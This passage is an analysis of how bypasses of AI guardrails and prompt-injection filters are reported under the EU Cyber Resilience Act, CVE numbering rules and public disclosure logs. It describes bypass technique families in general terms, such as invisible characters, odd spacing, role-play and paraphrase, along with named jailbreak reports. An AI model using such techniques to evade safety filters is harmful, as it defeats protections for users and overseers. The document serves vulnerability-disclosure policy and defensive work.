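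The warning itself will probably leak. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking it, as in the earlier example with vendors, the chance of at least one leak among 200 customers is 98%. An early warning to customers should therefore contain nothing that would be dangerous if made public, and a vendor with thousands of customers might as well publish it.

Permanent secrecy is sometimes right for part of a report. The Linux kernel's security team keeps what finders send it confidential even after the fix, but it signs no NDAs, so finders are free to publish their own work. The AI bounty programmes leave the decision to publish to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's narrower NDA is a better model because it would keep only the most dangerous material secret permanently.

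### The Cyber Resilience Act

A private embargo doesn't cancel a legal duty to report. The main new duty comes from the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), which sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of its rules take effect on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page confirms.

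Manufacturers must now report two kinds of event. One is a vulnerability that a malicious actor is exploiting, and the other is a severe incident affecting the security of a product. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines, which run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware:

- **Within 24 hours:** an early warning.
- **Within 72 hours:** a fuller notification.
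- **Final report:** for a vulnerability, 14 days after a corrective measure is available, and for an incident, within a month.

The reports go to the manufacturer's national computer security response team and to ENISA, and the national team passes them to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available.

Whether the Act covers a guardrail depends on how the vendor supplies it. Article 3 covers software products, including components that a company places on the market separately, so a guardrail sold as a download seems to be covered. The Act also covers "remote data processing", which means processing at a distance that the product needs for one of its functions, done by software that the manufacturer designed or takes responsibility for. If a vendor sells an installable gateway that sends text to the vendor's hosted classifier, the Act probably covers the classifier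 as part of the gateway. A hosted filter that customers only call over the network is probably not a product in this sense, so the Act may not apply to it directly.

It is less clear how the Act applies to free downloads, because it targets products that companies supply commercially. Organisations that support open-source software have lighter duties and, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, must report only to the extent that they are involved with covered products. Whether this applies to a large company that gives away a filter's weights as part of its wider business may depend on the details.

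### Is an exploited bypass a vulnerability?

Neither the Act's definitions nor ENISA's answers mention guardrails or bypasses. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, and a reliable way past a security filter fits that definition well. The reporting duty applies only if there is also reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. *Actively exploited vulnerability*, a guide to the term, describes such exploitation as using a flaw to breach the security of users or other people.

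If an attacker gets an instruction past a prompt injection filter and steals a company's emails, this very likely counts, because the product has a flaw, the attacker used it without permission, and security was breached. Getting a shop's chatbot to swear probably doesn't count, because it hardly breaches anyone's security. Getting past a filter to obtain help with a weapon is a difficult case. The danger may be far greater than in the email theft, but the person hasn't broken into anybody's system or taken anybody's data, and the Act is about cybersecurity. A regulator may eventually have to decide.

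A vendor that refuses to call a bypass a vulnerability might still have to report the email theft as a severe incident. ENISA's severe incidents include events that harm a product's ability to protect the confidentiality of sensitive data, and many prompt injection filters are meant to protect data.

A finder's private report doesn't start the clock by itself, because good-faith testing is not malicious exploitation. A filter that misses an attack raises no alarm, so the vendor may first hear of the attack from someone else. A customer's complaint or a news story can start the clock, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, and the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. A vendor could therefore have to report attacks on an old filter years later if customers still run it on their servers. cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation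 (EU) 2024/2847* explains that a vendor becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, so it doesn't have to report every rumour.

### When an embargo meets a legal deadline

In a hypothetical case, a finder reports a bypass to the vendor of a covered filter on 1 March 2027, and they agree on a 90-day embargo ending on 30 May. On the morning of 10 March, the vendor confirms that criminals are using the bypass to steal customers' emails. It must send the authorities an early warning by the next morning and a fuller notification by the morning of 13 March. If it releases a corrected filter on 20 March, it must submit a final report by 3 April. None of these steps requires the vendor to publish the method, so the embargo could in principle continue until 30 May.

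By then, though, the embargo protects very little, because some attackers already have the bypass and secrecy mostly keeps customers from defending themselves. Project Zero's seven-day limit for flaws under attack would move publication up to about 17 March. The Act also requires manufacturers to tell affected users about an exploited vulnerability and, where necessary, how to reduce the risk. An embargo agreement should therefore let the vendor warn customers and authorities without asking the finder first, and let the finder publish sooner once attacks begin.

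The authorities don't need a working input at the start. On ENISA's form, the general nature of the flaw and of the exploit is due within 72 hours, and a full description is due only in the final report. This helps with a bypass because every office that holds the exact wording could leak it. The national team can also delay sharing a report in exceptional cases. One ground in a delegated regulation from the European Union (2026) allows a delay of up to 72 hours while a mitigation is on its way.

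The deadline for the final report on a bypass is less clear. The report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. That date is easy to identify for a software patch, but a guardrail vendor might lower a threshold on Monday, add a text signature on Tuesday and release a retrained model three weeks later. If the lower threshold counts as a mitigating measure, the vendor would have to submit its final report before the better fix exists.

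Outsiders will see little of this process. When Perez complained that quiet fixes leave people unaware of security changes, Greg KH replied that reports under the Act would eventually give them a feed to follow. But the reports now required go to authorities and cover only exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. ENISA will add vulnerabilities to a public European database after vendors fix them. If nobody has exploited a bypass, or the vendor sells only a hosted service, the finder can't rely on the Act to make the vendor tell anyone.

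## Do CVE-style identifiers fit bypasses?

A finder who wants customers to hear about a bypass can also ask for a CVE identifier, which puts a flaw in a public catalogue whether or not anyone has exploited it. None of Mindgard's reports about guardrails led to one, partly because of the rules for assigning identifiers and partly because people disagree about whether a missed attack is a flaw at all.

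### Five jobs for one number

An identifier serves five purposes for the bug in the PDF reader. It gives the bug one name, and it lets anyone who receives two reports of the bug recognise them as duplicates. Its record lists the affected versions and, after the patch, the fixed one. A scanner, which checks what software a company has installed, can compare the installed versions with that list and raise an alarm if one is affected.

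A CVE-style identifier can easily serve as a name for a bypass. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the catalogue exists to solve a naming problem. Bypasses have that problem too, since people mostly refer to them by the title of a paper or a blog post. When Google closed a report in the Trendyol case as a duplicate, a public identifier could have shown which earlier report it duplicated and how that report was resolved.

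Duplicate reports are harder to recognise for bypasses than for software bugs. Two reports about a PDF reader describe the same bug if one patch fixes both. Two bypasses can exploit the same weakness without sharing any words, or look nearly identical and need separate fixes. A vendor could retrain its filter on one bypass and check whether it now blocks the other. By that test, the mathematical notation technique in Sangfor's results was a separate flaw, because five rounds of retraining on other threats helped only a little against it. But the result depends on how the vendor retrains, so vendors might disagree about whether two reports are duplicates.

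A list of affected versions leaves out the customer's threshold and policy, which can decide whether the bypass works. Partial fixes are also awkward to record, because a CVE record marks a version as affected, unaffected or unknown, while a retrained filter might block 97% of the attacks. The description can include that figure, but a scanner can't easily use it there.

CVE-style identifiers are least useful for vulnerability scanning. A customer of a hosted filter has nothing installed to scan. If the customer has downloaded the model's weights, a scanner could recognise the original file but would probably miss a retrained and renamed copy. Even a correct match would show only that the customer has the affected version, not that the bypass works with the customer's settings. Testing the customer's filter would settle that, but the tester would need a working bypass input.

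### Is a missed attack a vulnerability?

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A guardrail is meant to enforce a policy, so a bypass seems to fit the definition.

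Rule 4.1.6 excludes most bypasses because CNAs should not normally count a way past "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability. Exceptions include a detection technique that is fundamentally ineffective and a specific vulnerability in how someone implemented a technique.

The rules set no failure rate at which a filter becomes fundamentally ineffective. The research filter that let through all 100 plainly worded harmful requests in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study would be a strong candidate. The case is much less clear for LlamaFirewall, which missed about half of Trendyol's 100 attacks, because attacks chosen to get past a filter don't show how it performs on other attacks.

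The exception for implementation flaws is more useful. Suppose a filter silently approves any text past a certain length without reading it, or a programming error switches off a check when a message contains an unusual character. An engineer can find the cause and correct it, as with the PDF bug. A paraphrase that the classifier wrongly scores as harmless has no such cause, and rule 4.1.6 is probably about cases like it.

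Before August, the exception was worded differently. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, a detection bypass could count if, for instance, the product missed a particular pattern that it was explicitly claimed to catch. A company that advertised resistance to odd spacing and failed to provide it was therefore more likely to get a CVE identifier than one that promised only "advanced protection". The new wording drops this example, and the revision history describes the change only as a clarification. A broken promise may still help a finder's case, because the listed exceptions are still only examples and the rules elsewhere leave violations of security claims to a CNA's judgment.

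CNAs should also treat an insecure default as a vulnerability, especially if it is surprising or poorly documented, but not a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the defaults. If a vendor shipped a guardrail with its main check switched off and didn't tell customers, the product could receive an identifier even if nobody had crafted an input to bypass it. A customer's decision to use a documented setting that logs violations instead of blocking them would not count as a vulnerability in the product.

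When a CNA still can't decide after a good-faith effort, the rules advise it to assign an identifier so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. The rules also forbid CNAs from refusing solely because a product is AI. These provisions help a finder with a borderline case, but they don't override rule 4.1.6.

### Who gets to decide

The vendor has a lot of influence over whether a bypass gets an identifier. The CNA with the most suitable scope, often the vendor itself, gets the first chance to assign one. If a vendor decides that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. So a guardrail company could probably assign identifiers to bypasses of its own product if it wanted to. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, is already a CNA.

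A vendor's refusal to assign an identifier can be overruled. Once a flaw is public, the vendor has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses, doesn't answer, or has already announced that it won't assign identifiers for such flaws, a Root (an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs) must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must have another CNA assign the identifier. Before publication, a finder whose report the vendor rejects has to use the CVE Program's dispute process instead. Finders can therefore get an outside decision sooner by publishing first, which is an unfortunate incentive when a bypass is dangerous to describe.

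Under a new rule, every CNA must offer a way to request an identifier without agreeing to terms that restrict assigning it or publishing the record. A CNA that offers no such way loses its right to decide first whether to assign an identifier. An NDA like those in the AI bounty programmes would be hard to reconcile with this rule if signing it were the only way to make a request.

### Counting flaws when products share a weakness

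CNAs give separate identifiers to flaws that vendors can fix independently. If a CNA isn't sure whether two issues are independently fixable, it should assign one identifier. If the same flaw affects several products, the number depends on whether they share the vulnerable code:

- **Shared code:** one identifier for all the products.
- **No shared code:** a different identifier for each product.
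- **Uncertain:** also a different identifier for each.

Nobody wrote these rules for learned filters. NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, both inherited Llama weights, which training then changed in different ways. A bypass that exploits the inherited weights gets one identifier if a CNA treats them as shared code, but two if it treats each model's weights as new code. An outside finder usually can't tell whether a miss comes from the base model or from later training, so the rule for uncertain cases would often apply, and each product would get a separate identifier.

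Another rule covers companies that build on someone else's product. Suppose three companies sell gateways that call the same filter, and the filter misses text with odd spacing. If a gateway could remove the spacing first, there is a secure way to use the filter, so each gateway that fails to do this gets its own identifier. If the gateways can't fix the problem, they share one identifier.

Partial fixes complicate the count further. When a fix is incomplete, a CNA may assign a new identifier to the remaining vulnerability or keep using the old one. This choice comes up occasionally for ordinary software, but it could come up after every round of retraining a guardrail, since some rewordings of a bypass nearly always still work. Assigning a new identifier each time would fill the catalogue with records of one technique, while keeping the old one would leave the vendor with a record it could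 never close.

### Hosted filters and flaws without a fix

Under the CVE rules, CNAs should assign identifiers to vulnerabilities "whether or not a Fix is available", and even when a product no longer receives fixes. The objection that bypasses shouldn't get identifiers because nobody can completely fix them would therefore need support from other parts of the rules.

Hosted services can have identifiers too. If every affected product exists only as a hosted service, the record must include a tag indicating this. According to the minutes of a December 2024 meeting of the CVE Board (2024), which governs the rules, Google and Microsoft had both adopted identifiers for flaws that require no action from customers.

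A recent record shows how this can work for an AI product. The entry for CWE-1427, the Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, is accompanied by records that cite it, including one for Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted coding service. Amazon listed the affected period as 18 May to 30 October 2026, in place of version numbers, and told customers they had nothing to do. The flaw arose only when the service ran certain models, and the description names five examples. A guardrail vendor could use the same format, with dates for versions and a sentence about the settings at which the bypass worked. (The record also shows how easily such details go wrong. Its description counts only versions before 30 October as affected, while the version field includes that day as well.)

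A CNA may reserve an identifier during an embargo, but it must reject the identifier if nobody eventually publishes the flaw. A public page must also give information about the specific vulnerability. That page needn't contain a working input, and notices as general as Mindgard's from 2024 might satisfy the rule. But a record should also say enough to distinguish its flaw from similar ones. For a bypass, that usually means describing the technique, which may be most of what an attacker needs.

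### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* offers the most developed argument against assigning identifiers to models. It compares a model to a database. In a SQL injection attack, someone sends a website text that the database treats as a command. The database is working as designed, so the flaw is in the website, which should have checked the text first. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is likewise processing its input as it was trained to.

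NVIDIA proposes two questions about any suggested identifier for a model: did the model fail at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and is the issue specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it? It thinks both answers are almost always no. Its one partial exception is a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, because the bad weights are a particular file that people can identify and remove.

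Both answers can change when the model is a guardrail. A guardrail's intended function is to tell attacks from harmless text, so when it misses an attack it fails at that function, though such failures are expected. The answer to NVIDIA's second question depends on how widely the technique works. An identifier for one product adds little if the technique works on nearly every filter, but it is useful in just the way NVIDIA wants if the technique works on only one version of that product and the next version stops it.

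NVIDIA also blames jailbreaks on the surrounding application, which "does not detect or bound adversarial queries". Customers buy guardrails to detect those queries, so the argument, taken at face value, moves responsibility from the protected model to the layer where the guardrail sits.

A downloadable filter such as Prompt Guard complicates this because it is also a set of weights. NVIDIA could consistently reply that the filter's errors are normal model behaviour too, and that the customer's application is at fault for relying on it. But CNAs shouldn't assign identifiers to products that were never publicly available, so a bypass of a company's internal assistant might get no identifier, even if hundreds of companies used the same filter. NVIDIA has a stake in the answer, since it supplies both models and guardrails.

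### OpenAI's exclusions

OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products and set out its policy for assigning CVE identifiers in November 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). It excludes jailbreaks and "policy bypasses" as matters of model safety and asks people to report them through other channels. It generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. To qualify, a flaw must also be exploitable and important.

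A bypass of gpt-oss-safeguard, the classifier that OpenAI releases for download, falls between these categories. It would be a flaw in software that OpenAI distributes, and customers might have to install new weights to fix it. It would also literally be a policy bypass, because the classifier's only job is to apply a written policy. OpenAI's exclusion makes more sense for ChatGPT, where a bad answer is one of many possible outputs, than for a classifier that only outputs judgments about other text.

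OpenAI's importance requirement is also stricter than the CVE Program's guidance, under which any public disclosure that meets the criteria should get an identifier regardless of severity. Because OpenAI has announced its exclusions in advance, a finder who has published an excluded bypass could ask a Root to decide. The Root would have to apply rule 4.1.6 and might well agree with OpenAI.

### A chatbot that users could talk around

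Other CNAs have assigned CVE identifiers to some bypasses. In March 2026 INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, assigned CVE-2026-4399 to a flaw in Millie, a chatbot made by 1millionbot. According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot* (2026), a user could word questions to get around the chatbot's restrictions and obtain prohibited or off-topic answers, or get it to do unrelated work at 1millionbot's expense. INCIBE rated the flaw high severity.

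This is a jailbreak of an application's own restrictions, not a bypass of a separately supplied guardrail. Still, it is close to what OpenAI's policy excludes, and it shows that a jailbreak can get an identifier when a CNA is willing to assign one. It also fits NVIDIA's position, since the identifier was assigned to the chatbot and not to the OpenAI model it apparently uses.

The record serves some of an identifier's purposes badly. It lists version 3.6.0 as affected and treats all others as unaffected, but it also says that 1millionbot fixed the flaw in 3.6.0. INCIBE's notice of the same title says that versions before 3.6.0 are affected, which must be the intended meaning. A scanner relying on the record would flag customers who had the fix and miss those who didn't. This is a clerical error that could happen with any software.

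A deeper problem is that a customer can't tell from the record whether 1millionbot blocked only the reported wording or the whole technique.

The weakness classification is also unsettled. The record uses CWE-1427, but a later version of the database page, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4399* (2026), gives CWE-77 (command injection), the broader category above it. The identifier has been more consistent. GCVE (2026), a parallel catalogue, lists the flaw as GCVE-0-2026-4399, so anyone can match it to the CVE entry.

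### The antivirus evasions of 2012

Detection failures in security products had CVE identifiers long before anyone sold guardrails. Suman Jana and Vitaly Shmatikov found 45 ways to hide a virus from antivirus software, and each had its own identifier, from CVE-2012-1419 to CVE-2012-1463. Jana, posting as sumanj (2012), announced them on a mailing list in *Evasion attacks expoliting file-parsing vulnerabilities in antivirus products*.

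The evasions worked with existing viruses. In many of them, the researchers altered a file so that the antivirus program misread its format or layout and looked for the virus in the wrong place. The ordinary program that opened the file ignored the alteration and unpacked the virus intact. In several tests, a harmless standard file that antivirus products are meant to recognise stood in for the virus.

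That probably explains why these evasions fitted the catalogue. Each came from a specific mistake in how named versions of named products read a file, and an engineer could correct it. Today they would have a good claim to the exception for implementation flaws. An antivirus program can miss a brand-new virus without any comparable mistake, and rule 4.1.6 would normally exclude that case.

In some guardrail bypasses, the filter and the model read the same input differently, as the antivirus program and the unpacking program did. A filter may block a plainly worded request but miss it when someone scatters invisible characters through the text, while the model behind the filter still understands it. Normalising the input can correct much of this mismatch.

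Role-play and paraphrase are different because they change what the text appears to mean. The filter reads every word correctly but still misclassifies the request. A finder can often tell the two kinds of bypass apart by sending the same request without the disguise. If the filter blocks the plain version, and the disguise changes only how software reads the characters, the finder has a good argument for an identifier. If the disguise changes the story, tone or apparent purpose, the bypass is more like the new virus.

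The 2012 series also shows how differently CNAs can count. Each identifier covers a technique rather than a product, so CVE-2012-1437 covers one product, from Comodo, while MITRE's *CVE-2012-1443* (2012) covers 35, including ones from Microsoft, Kaspersky and Symantec. MITRE assigned CVE-2012-1443, and the entry still includes its note that the identifier might be split if someone showed that the vendors had made the mistake independently. Under the current rules, the same uncertainty about shared code would favour a separate identifier for each product from the start.

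A scanner would also find nothing to match in MITRE's record alone, because the record names all 35 products in its prose description but has "n/a" in the fields for vendor, product and version. The US National Vulnerability Database can add a structured list later.

### Guidance for AI is still unsettled

The CVE Program knows that its rules don't settle AI cases. In December 2024 a member of its board warned that without clear guidelines, outside organisations might decide which AI issues the catalogue covers. The program's AI Working Group then surveyed its members about which cases deserved identifiers, and the CVE Board (2025) heard in January that the results were "surprisingly mixed". A finder should expect different answers from different CNAs, since even specialists who had volunteered to work on the question couldn't agree.

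By October the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The playbook concentrates on prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The group thought most problems arise in applications rather than in models, which is broadly NVIDIA's view. Board members wanted the guidance to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and many liked the idea of publishing case studies. The minutes don't mention guardrails, but a case study about a guardrail would be an efficient way to show what rule 4.1.6 means in practice.

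More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the July 2026 forum, which was mainly about AI tools that find flaws in ordinary software. Some participants had seen the number of reports rise tenfold or more, with many duplicates and false alarms. Prompt attacks appear in the notes only in a list of new risks. Participants also complained about gaps in how records identify products, but they reached no clear consensus on how far the program should change.

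Those complaints are still relevant because a language model can write hundreds of variants of a bypass in minutes, and a tired analyst could mistake each one for a new finding. If CNAs accepted bypasses without a firm rule for grouping them, the variants would add to a backlog that is already causing burnout. This is a better practical objection to numbering bypasses than the claim that nobody can fix them.

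### Other things to number

CVE isn't the only way to name a problem. The alternatives differ mainly in what a single number stands for.

| Scheme | What one number stands for | Main drawback for a guardrail bypass |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A flaw in one product, or in several that share code | Excludes most failures of imperfect detection |
| CWE | A type of weakness | Doesn't identify a product or an incident |
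| CERT/CC note | A case that a coordinator handled, possibly covering several flaws and vendors | Needs a coordinator to take the case |
| Promptfoo | An attack described in research | Has no product versions or record of fixes |

CWE-1427 describes applications that build prompts from external text in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the user's words from the developer's instructions. This description fits a chatbot better than a filter. It could fit a guardrail that is a language model, if the guardrail follows instructions in an attacker's text to approve it. It fits poorly when a classifier simply gives the wrong score. According to the entry, jailbreaking may have a different root cause.

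By early December 2026, 32 CVE records cited CWE-1427, but not all of them belong there. One is for a flaw in an IBM operating system that could let a user gain administrator privileges through an unsafe call to a software library, which has no apparent connection to prompts. Anyone using the category to count prompt injection flaws would have to read every record.

CERT/CC's numbers are more flexible because CERT/CC assigns them to cases. VU#667211, for example, covers two jailbreaks and eight services. The coordinator can assign a number without first deciding whether the services share code or whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. But readers can't tell from the case's note which vendor fixed what unless someone keeps it updated.

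0DIN covers only flaws in models, so it is unlikely to accept a bypass of a separate filter. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, runs a database that does include guardrails. Its entry *LLM Guardrail Evasion* covers the methods that Hackett and colleagues tested on six guardrails, under the number LMVD-eae1e2e8. According to the entry, this number is not a CVE identifier and has no severity rating, and no independent reproduction is on record.

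The entry is easy to find and names all six products, which is more than the CVE catalogue offers for the same research. But it combines two families of technique, disguising characters and swapping words, and a vendor might fix the first without affecting the second. It also lists no versions or vendor responses, so a customer of Azure's Prompt Shield wouldn't learn from it about Microsoft's later mitigations.

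### One technique, six products

In a hypothetical case, a finder reports a technique that disguises characters to the vendors of six guardrails. Sixty days later, the finder runs the same private set of test attacks on each guardrail.

| Product | Supplied as | Attacks blocked at first | Attacks blocked on day 60 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hosted service | 20% | 98% | The vendor updated every customer on day 12 |
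| B | Download | 35% | 96% in version 2.1 | Many customers still run version 2.0 |
| C | Download, retrained from B | 30% | 30% | The vendor never replied |
| D | Hosted service | 55% | 80% | The vendor released a partial fix |
| E | Download | 10% | 10% | The vendor calls the misses normal behaviour |
| F | Hosted service | 94% | 94% | The vendor says it isn't affected |

With **one number** for all six vendors, anybody can ask a vendor whether its product resists the technique, and a seventh vendor can see that it should test its own. But the record would have to hold six different histories. It would be wrong to mark it as fixed because A has fixed its product, or as unfixed because E hasn't. If several of the vendors are CNAs, they are supposed to cooperate on assigning the identifier, and if they can't agree, an organisation above them decides which one assigns it. A vendor that has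 finished its own fix has little reason to keep the record up to date for its competitors.

Assigning **six numbers** follows the CVE rules more closely, if the bypass qualifies at all. Each vendor maintains its own record, and B's customers can see that they need version 2.1. But B and C might share a number if a CNA counts their common weights as shared code, F might not need one, and E's vendor would probably refuse. The finder would then have perhaps three or four records, each describing the technique in different words. A customer comparing products would find nothing under E's name and could easily take that as a good sign.

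The third option is **a technique number linked to product records**. The technique's record would give a general description, the date of the first report and the kinds of filter it is likely to affect. Each product record would give the version or date, the settings tested, the share of attacks blocked, the share of similar harmless requests blocked, and the date of the test. D's record could show 80% without anyone deciding whether that counts as fixed. E's record would show the finder's result beside the vendor's objection. C's record could link to B's, so that C's customers would know a better version of the original exists.

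This option needs the most records. With *t* techniques and *n* products, one number per technique makes *t* records, one per affected product makes up to *tn*, and the linked scheme makes up to

t + tn.

For ten techniques and six products, these come to 10, 60 and 70 records. The ten extra records are worth keeping because they make it possible to find every product that a technique affects. The harder work is judging where one technique ends and the next begins, and testing products whose vendors won't cooperate.

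Finders can approximate the linked scheme without waiting for a new catalogue. CVE rules already encourage CNAs to use descriptions and references to explain how identifiers relate. A finder could publish one general notice that names the technique and ask each CNA to cite it. For products that don't qualify for a CVE identifier, the finder could list the results in the notice itself. Customers of E could then find its results there, even though E's vendor had refused to assign any identifiers.

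## Does it help to log disclosure attempts in public?

A finder can record that they reported a bypass even if the vendor refuses to give it an identifier. A disclosure log collects such records. An advisory for the bug in the PDF reader would describe the flaw and list the affected versions, while a log entry might record only that someone reported a flaw to the maker on 3 March. Because the entry leaves out how the flaw works, the finder can publish the entry while the details are still under embargo.

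### Project Zero's Reporting Transparency trial

Google Project Zero started the best-known log for ordinary software on 29 July 2025, as a trial called Reporting Transparency. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team publishes the name of the vendor or open-source project, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires. The deadline hasn't changed. Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google uses to find flaws, follows the same policy.

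Willis, who announced the trial for Project Zero, wants it to shorten what the team calls the upstream patch gap. A phone chip maker may finish a fix long before the phone makers that use its chips pass the fix on to customers. Phone makers can learn from a public alert that a fix is probably coming and that they should ask about it.

Downloadable guardrails have a similar gap. If Meta publicly noted that it had received a report, companies that sell retrained copies of its filter would have a reason to ask about the report. The argument is weaker for hosted filters, which have fewer companies downstream. Willis concedes that for these vendors, the policy may only attract unwelcome attention to flaws that nobody else can fix.

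Google Project Zero moves a report into a second table once the vendor has fixed the flaw, refused to fix it or decided that the product is working as intended. The table has no column showing which of these happened. The 2025 table includes one report about a Pixel phone that was closed without a fix, and the only sign of this is "N/A" where the dates should be. The team publishes its own assessment of the vendor's refusal with the technical report, but a customer who reads only the table won't learn the reason.

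### Counting the outcomes

Readers can count the outcomes of the reports from the dates in the tables. The counts below exclude 2026 reports whose 90 days had not ended by 3 November, because including only the quickest fixes among them would make the vendors' record look better than it is.

| Outcome | Reported June to December 2025 | Reported January to 5 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 25 | 37 |
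| Fixed within the next 14 days | 8 | 3 |
| Fixed later than that | 4 | 0 |
| Past the deadline and still unfixed | 1 | 6 |
| Closed without a fix | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 46 |

(The 2025 column runs to the table's last update, in March 2026. It counts once a report that the table lists twice, and corrects a fix time that the table gives as 98 days although its dates are 90 days apart.)

Vendors fixed 73 of 84 flaws (87%) within 104 days, excluding the report that was closed without a fix. Project Zero's figure for the decade before the trial was 96.9%. So there is no sign yet that public alerts make vendors faster. The lower rate doesn't show that alerts slow vendors down, because the numbers are small and the team has recently concentrated on chips and drivers, which take longer to fix.

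The tables are even less informative about the upstream gap. Google Project Zero's 2026 table has a column for the first user device known to have received each fix, which is marked "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports. The other 11 concern products from Microsoft, Oracle, Apple and Google, and in each case the device got the fix the day the vendor released it. None of these 11 entries measures a delay between one company's fix and another company's update. A 2025 entry does give a delay of this general kind. Samsung fixed a flaw in October, and the first phone known to have received the fix got it 21 days later.

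### Pressure on the right vendor

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), written when the trial began, the security writer Bruce Schneier liked the added pressure on vendors but worried that alerts with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when it reduces confidence in competitors' products.

A reader replied that half of the flaws then listed were in Google's own products. The later tables support the reader's point. Of the 11 reports that ran past 104 days or were still overdue at the last update, nine concern Google products, including two Pixel flaws that had gone unfixed for 231 days. One of the other two was a Samsung flaw only two days past its deadline. So far, the log has reflected worse on Google than on its rivals, but Google still has a conflict of interest because it chooses which products to examine.

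Severity is easier to add. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company TrendAI, acquires flaws from finders and reports them to vendors. Its *Upcoming Advisories* had 697 pending entries, each with the vendor, the dates and a severity rating. In an August feed, Zero Day Initiative (2026) gave a flaw in a set of Linux disk tools a CVSS score of 7.8 four days after reporting it to the vendor, without explaining how the flaw worked.

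Without a rating, a trivial flaw looks like a serious one. Big Sleep once reported a bug in FFmpeg, a video program that volunteers maintain. The bug was in code for playing the first 10 to 20 frames of a 1995 video game. *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, from It's FOSS, recounts that the maintainers asked why a company worth over a trillion dollars was using AI to find flaws in volunteers' code without supplying fixes. A public deadline puts the same pressure on those volunteers as on Apple, which can pay people to meet it.

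### Logs of AI flaws

Logs of AI flaws exist, but none works quite like Project Zero's. The closest are CERT/CC's notes, such as VU#667211, which list a status and dates for each vendor. But CERT/CC published them only when the 50-day embargo ended, so until then customers couldn't see that anyone was waiting for an answer.

Mindgard's pages about separately supplied guardrails are simpler. The page on Microsoft's Prompt Shield credits the finder and gives the dates when Mindgard told Microsoft and when it published the notice, but it has no field for the vendor's response. A customer would have to find Mindgard's separate article to learn that Microsoft responded and later deployed mitigations. A log without a response field can make a vendor that acted look the same as one that ignored the report.

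0DIN, the bounty programme for AI flaws, has the largest collection of reports, mostly about models' own safeguards. In August 2026 its *Public Disclosures* page listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones. 0DIN also advertised "hundreds of days of early access" there to paying customers. A later copy of the page listed 796 hidden reports and still only 92 public ones. Each public entry summarises the technique, so the listing is more like a set of short advisories than a log of attempts.

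The dates on 0DIN's entries are hard to interpret. *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Abbreviation Expansion"* has a "disclosed" date of 13 March 2025 and a "published" date of 23 October, 224 days later. "Disclosed" may mean that 0DIN told the vendors or that the finder told 0DIN, but it can't mean that the public was told. *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Apocalyptic Scenario" Tactic* credits a different finder but has the same "disclosed" date, which would fit 0DIN notifying vendors of several reports at once. Yet this entry includes test results for GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, which came out after that date. It doesn't show when, or whether, OpenAI and xAI heard about those results. Neither entry records a vendor's reply or a fix.

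0DIN's terms help explain why so much stays hidden. 0DIN sends vendors an overview and lets them opt in to the full report. It gives vendors of AI applications up to 120 days before it publishes a flaw. It sets no deadline for flaws in models, and publishes them only once it decides that they no longer materially affect mainstream models. Finders who accept payment must keep quiet until then. If a vendor never fixes a model flaw, the public may never hear of it, while 0DIN's paying customers can read the full prompts. Because 0DIN sells access to unpublished reports, it has a reason not to publish quickly.

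### When finders publish their own records

A finder whose reports get no response can also publish the correspondence. In January 2026 an independent researcher posted the sixth version of *Copies of reporting attempts of actively exploitable universal zero-day level exploits* (2026) on Zenodo, a public archive for research files. The researcher claims to have found flaws that affect every language model in commercial use and to have reported them to Google, Anthropic, xAI and several government agencies. According to the description, multiple reports, some with extensive video evidence, had gone unanswered for over 100 days.

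The researcher's notes, however, mention automatic replies from Anthropic and xAI, a form letter from Anthropic, and an answer from the EU's AI Office that the researcher considered a brush-off. "Unanswered" here seems partly to mean that nobody dealt with the substance. That could be a fair complaint, but a log should distinguish between an automatic receipt, a form letter and no reply.

A public log of disclosure attempts can show that someone sent a message, and a receipt can show that it arrived, but neither shows that the flaw is real. The record would look the same whether the company ignored a serious report or sensibly set aside a mistaken one. Confirmation from an independent tester would partly solve this problem.

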